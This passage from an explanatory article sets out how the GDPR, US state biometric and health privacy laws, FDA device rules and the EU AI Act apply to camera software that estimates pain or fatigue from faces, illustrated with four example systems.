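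A company can break the GDPR even when the data it uses aren't in a sensitive category. In the Budapest Bank case of 2022, Hungary's data protection authority found that a bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to infer customers' and employees' emotions from recorded voices. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, even though it didn't explicitly classify the voice data as biometric. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate bill, so a buyer should check their current status.

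### Illinois, Texas and Washington

US states have taken different approaches. The table shows the main features of three laws that a vendor of face-reading software is likely to meet:

| Law | What it covers | Consent | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Scans of face geometry, among others | Written release before collection | Anyone affected: $1,000 for a negligent violation, $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one |
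| Texas Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act | Records of face geometry, among others | Notice and consent; writing not required | The state attorney general: up to $25,000 per violation |
| Washington My Health My Data Act | Health information, including what software infers | Needed unless the data are necessary for a service the person requested | The attorney general and consumers |

Illinois is the riskiest place for vendors. People there can sue without showing that a scan harmed them. Before a 2024 amendment, the state's supreme court had held that each scan was a separate violation. A company whose camera checked a face every ten seconds could in theory have owed each user $240,000 for one 40-minute workout, even if it was merely negligent. The amendment limits each person to one recovery for repeated scans of the same kind by the same company. It also confirms that an electronic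 signature is enough for the release.

It is less certain that the Illinois law covers a camera that measures expressions without identifying anyone. The software locates points on the face, which could count as face geometry. In 2024 a federal appeals court on the west coast ruled in a case against Meta that the law covers only scans that can identify a person. The same year, a federal judge in Illinois allowed a claim to proceed against HireVue, whose software had analysed job applicants' faces in video interviews. Because these points can help identify someone, a vendor that stores them has a weaker defence than one that discards them. For either vendor, getting the written release would cost much less than a lawsuit.

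Texas has instead narrowed its biometric law. Since 1 January 2026 the law has exempted the development and offering of AI systems, unless someone uses the system to uniquely identify a specific individual. A pain camera in a gym probably falls outside the law unless it identifies which member it is filming.

Washington's law is the closest to the GDPR and suits pain scores better than the other two. It covers symptoms and bodily measurements, and expressly includes health information that an algorithm derives from other data. It therefore covers an app that estimates pain from a face if the company can link the estimate to a person, even if the app couldn't identify anyone by the face alone. Sharing the data requires separate consent, and selling them requires a signed authorisation. The law doesn't protect people acting as employees, so it would not help a warehouse worker.

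The Illinois and Washington laws exempt much of ordinary medical care, where the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, usually applies. The Texas biometric law has no similar exemption. State legislatures often amend these laws, so a vendor should read the current text before launch.

### Wellness product or medical device

In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to treat or prevent disease. The FDA judges intent largely from what the maker claims. Under its general wellness policy, revised in January 2026, it does not enforce device rules on low-risk products whose makers claim only general wellness uses, such as fitness.

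The same pain camera could therefore be a wellness product or a medical device, depending on what its maker claims. "Helps you pace your workout" is a wellness claim, while "detects shoulder injury" or "monitors your chronic back pain" is probably a medical one. The revised policy is more lenient toward non-invasive products that estimate bodily measurements, including blood pressure, unless the maker presents them as a substitute for a medical device.

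An app must still meet the second condition, low risk, however carefully its maker words its claims. An app that asks "Any pain?" when the user grimaces poses little risk. One that adds weight to the bar because the user's face looks calm could injure someone, so its maker would find it harder to argue that it is low-risk.

US law also exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions, but not software that analyses medical images or patterns in signals from a sensor. A clinic's pain camera does something very similar, so its vendor will probably need FDA authorisation.

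The EU draws a similar line. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is a medical device and normally needs approval from an independent body, while lifestyle and well-being software is not a medical device. Under the AI Act, AI in a device that needs this approval counts as high-risk, and the 2026 amendments kept this rule for medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the medical device rules, so vendors should check for changes to those too.

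### Four cases

Each of these systems estimates pain or fatigue from face video and does not infer emotions:

| System | EU AI Act | GDPR | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home fitness app | Outside emotion recognition; possibly high-risk as biometric categorisation | Health data; explicit consent unless everything stays on the phone | Wellness product if claims and risk stay low; Washington's health law applies |
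| Gym's cameras | As for the home app | Health data; explicit consent from everyone analysed | As for the home app; written release in Illinois |
| Employer's fatigue monitor | Outside the ban; high-risk if used to judge performance | Probably health data; consent rarely valid | Illinois law may apply; Washington's health law does not |
| Clinic's pain tool | High-risk if an independent body must approve the device | Health data; care can be the justification | Medical device; HIPAA usually applies |

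The home app is the easiest to keep legally simple. If it processes the video on the phone, shows the estimate only to the user and makes no medical claims, few of these laws will impose major requirements. Its developer should still plan for the possibility that the final EU guidelines treat pain levels as health categories.

It is harder to work out which laws apply to a gym's cameras than to an app running the same software, because the cameras film people who never installed the app. If the software also analysed the face of a member stretching in the background, the gym would need that member's consent. Trainers and cleaners work there, so any emotion feature could bring the system under the workplace ban, which could also protect students at a university gym. If the camera controls a motorised machine, such as a treadmill, its failure could hurt someone. Under the amended Act, this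 makes it a "safety component", which is one of the tests for a high-risk product.

Whether an employer's fatigue monitor is high-risk depends mostly on how the score is used. In its draft high-risk guidelines, the European Commission says that a system that measures fatigue may be high-risk if the employer uses it to monitor or evaluate performance, but not if its purpose is purely medical or safety-related. The Commission also excludes some tools that support workers in their tasks and alert only the worker. The legally safest design is therefore one that alerts only the worker, such as a forklift driver. If the scores reach a manager who decides on promotions, the system may become high-risk, whatever the contract calls it.

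Data protection law would still require the employer to show that it needs the camera, which Serco failed to do for its attendance scanners. In the United States, an employer should also ask a lawyer whether a pain or fatigue score counts as a medical examination, which federal disability law restricts.

The clinic's tool is subject to the most rules, but they are the best understood. The vendor has to get the tool authorised for the country and type of patient, as PainChek did for its app in Australia and Europe. Under the GDPR, the clinic can often rely on the provision of care instead of consent as its legal basis, though it must still tell patients what the camera infers. That basis covers only the patient's own treatment, so a vendor that wants to keep the videos to train its next model needs a separate justification, usually the patient's consent.
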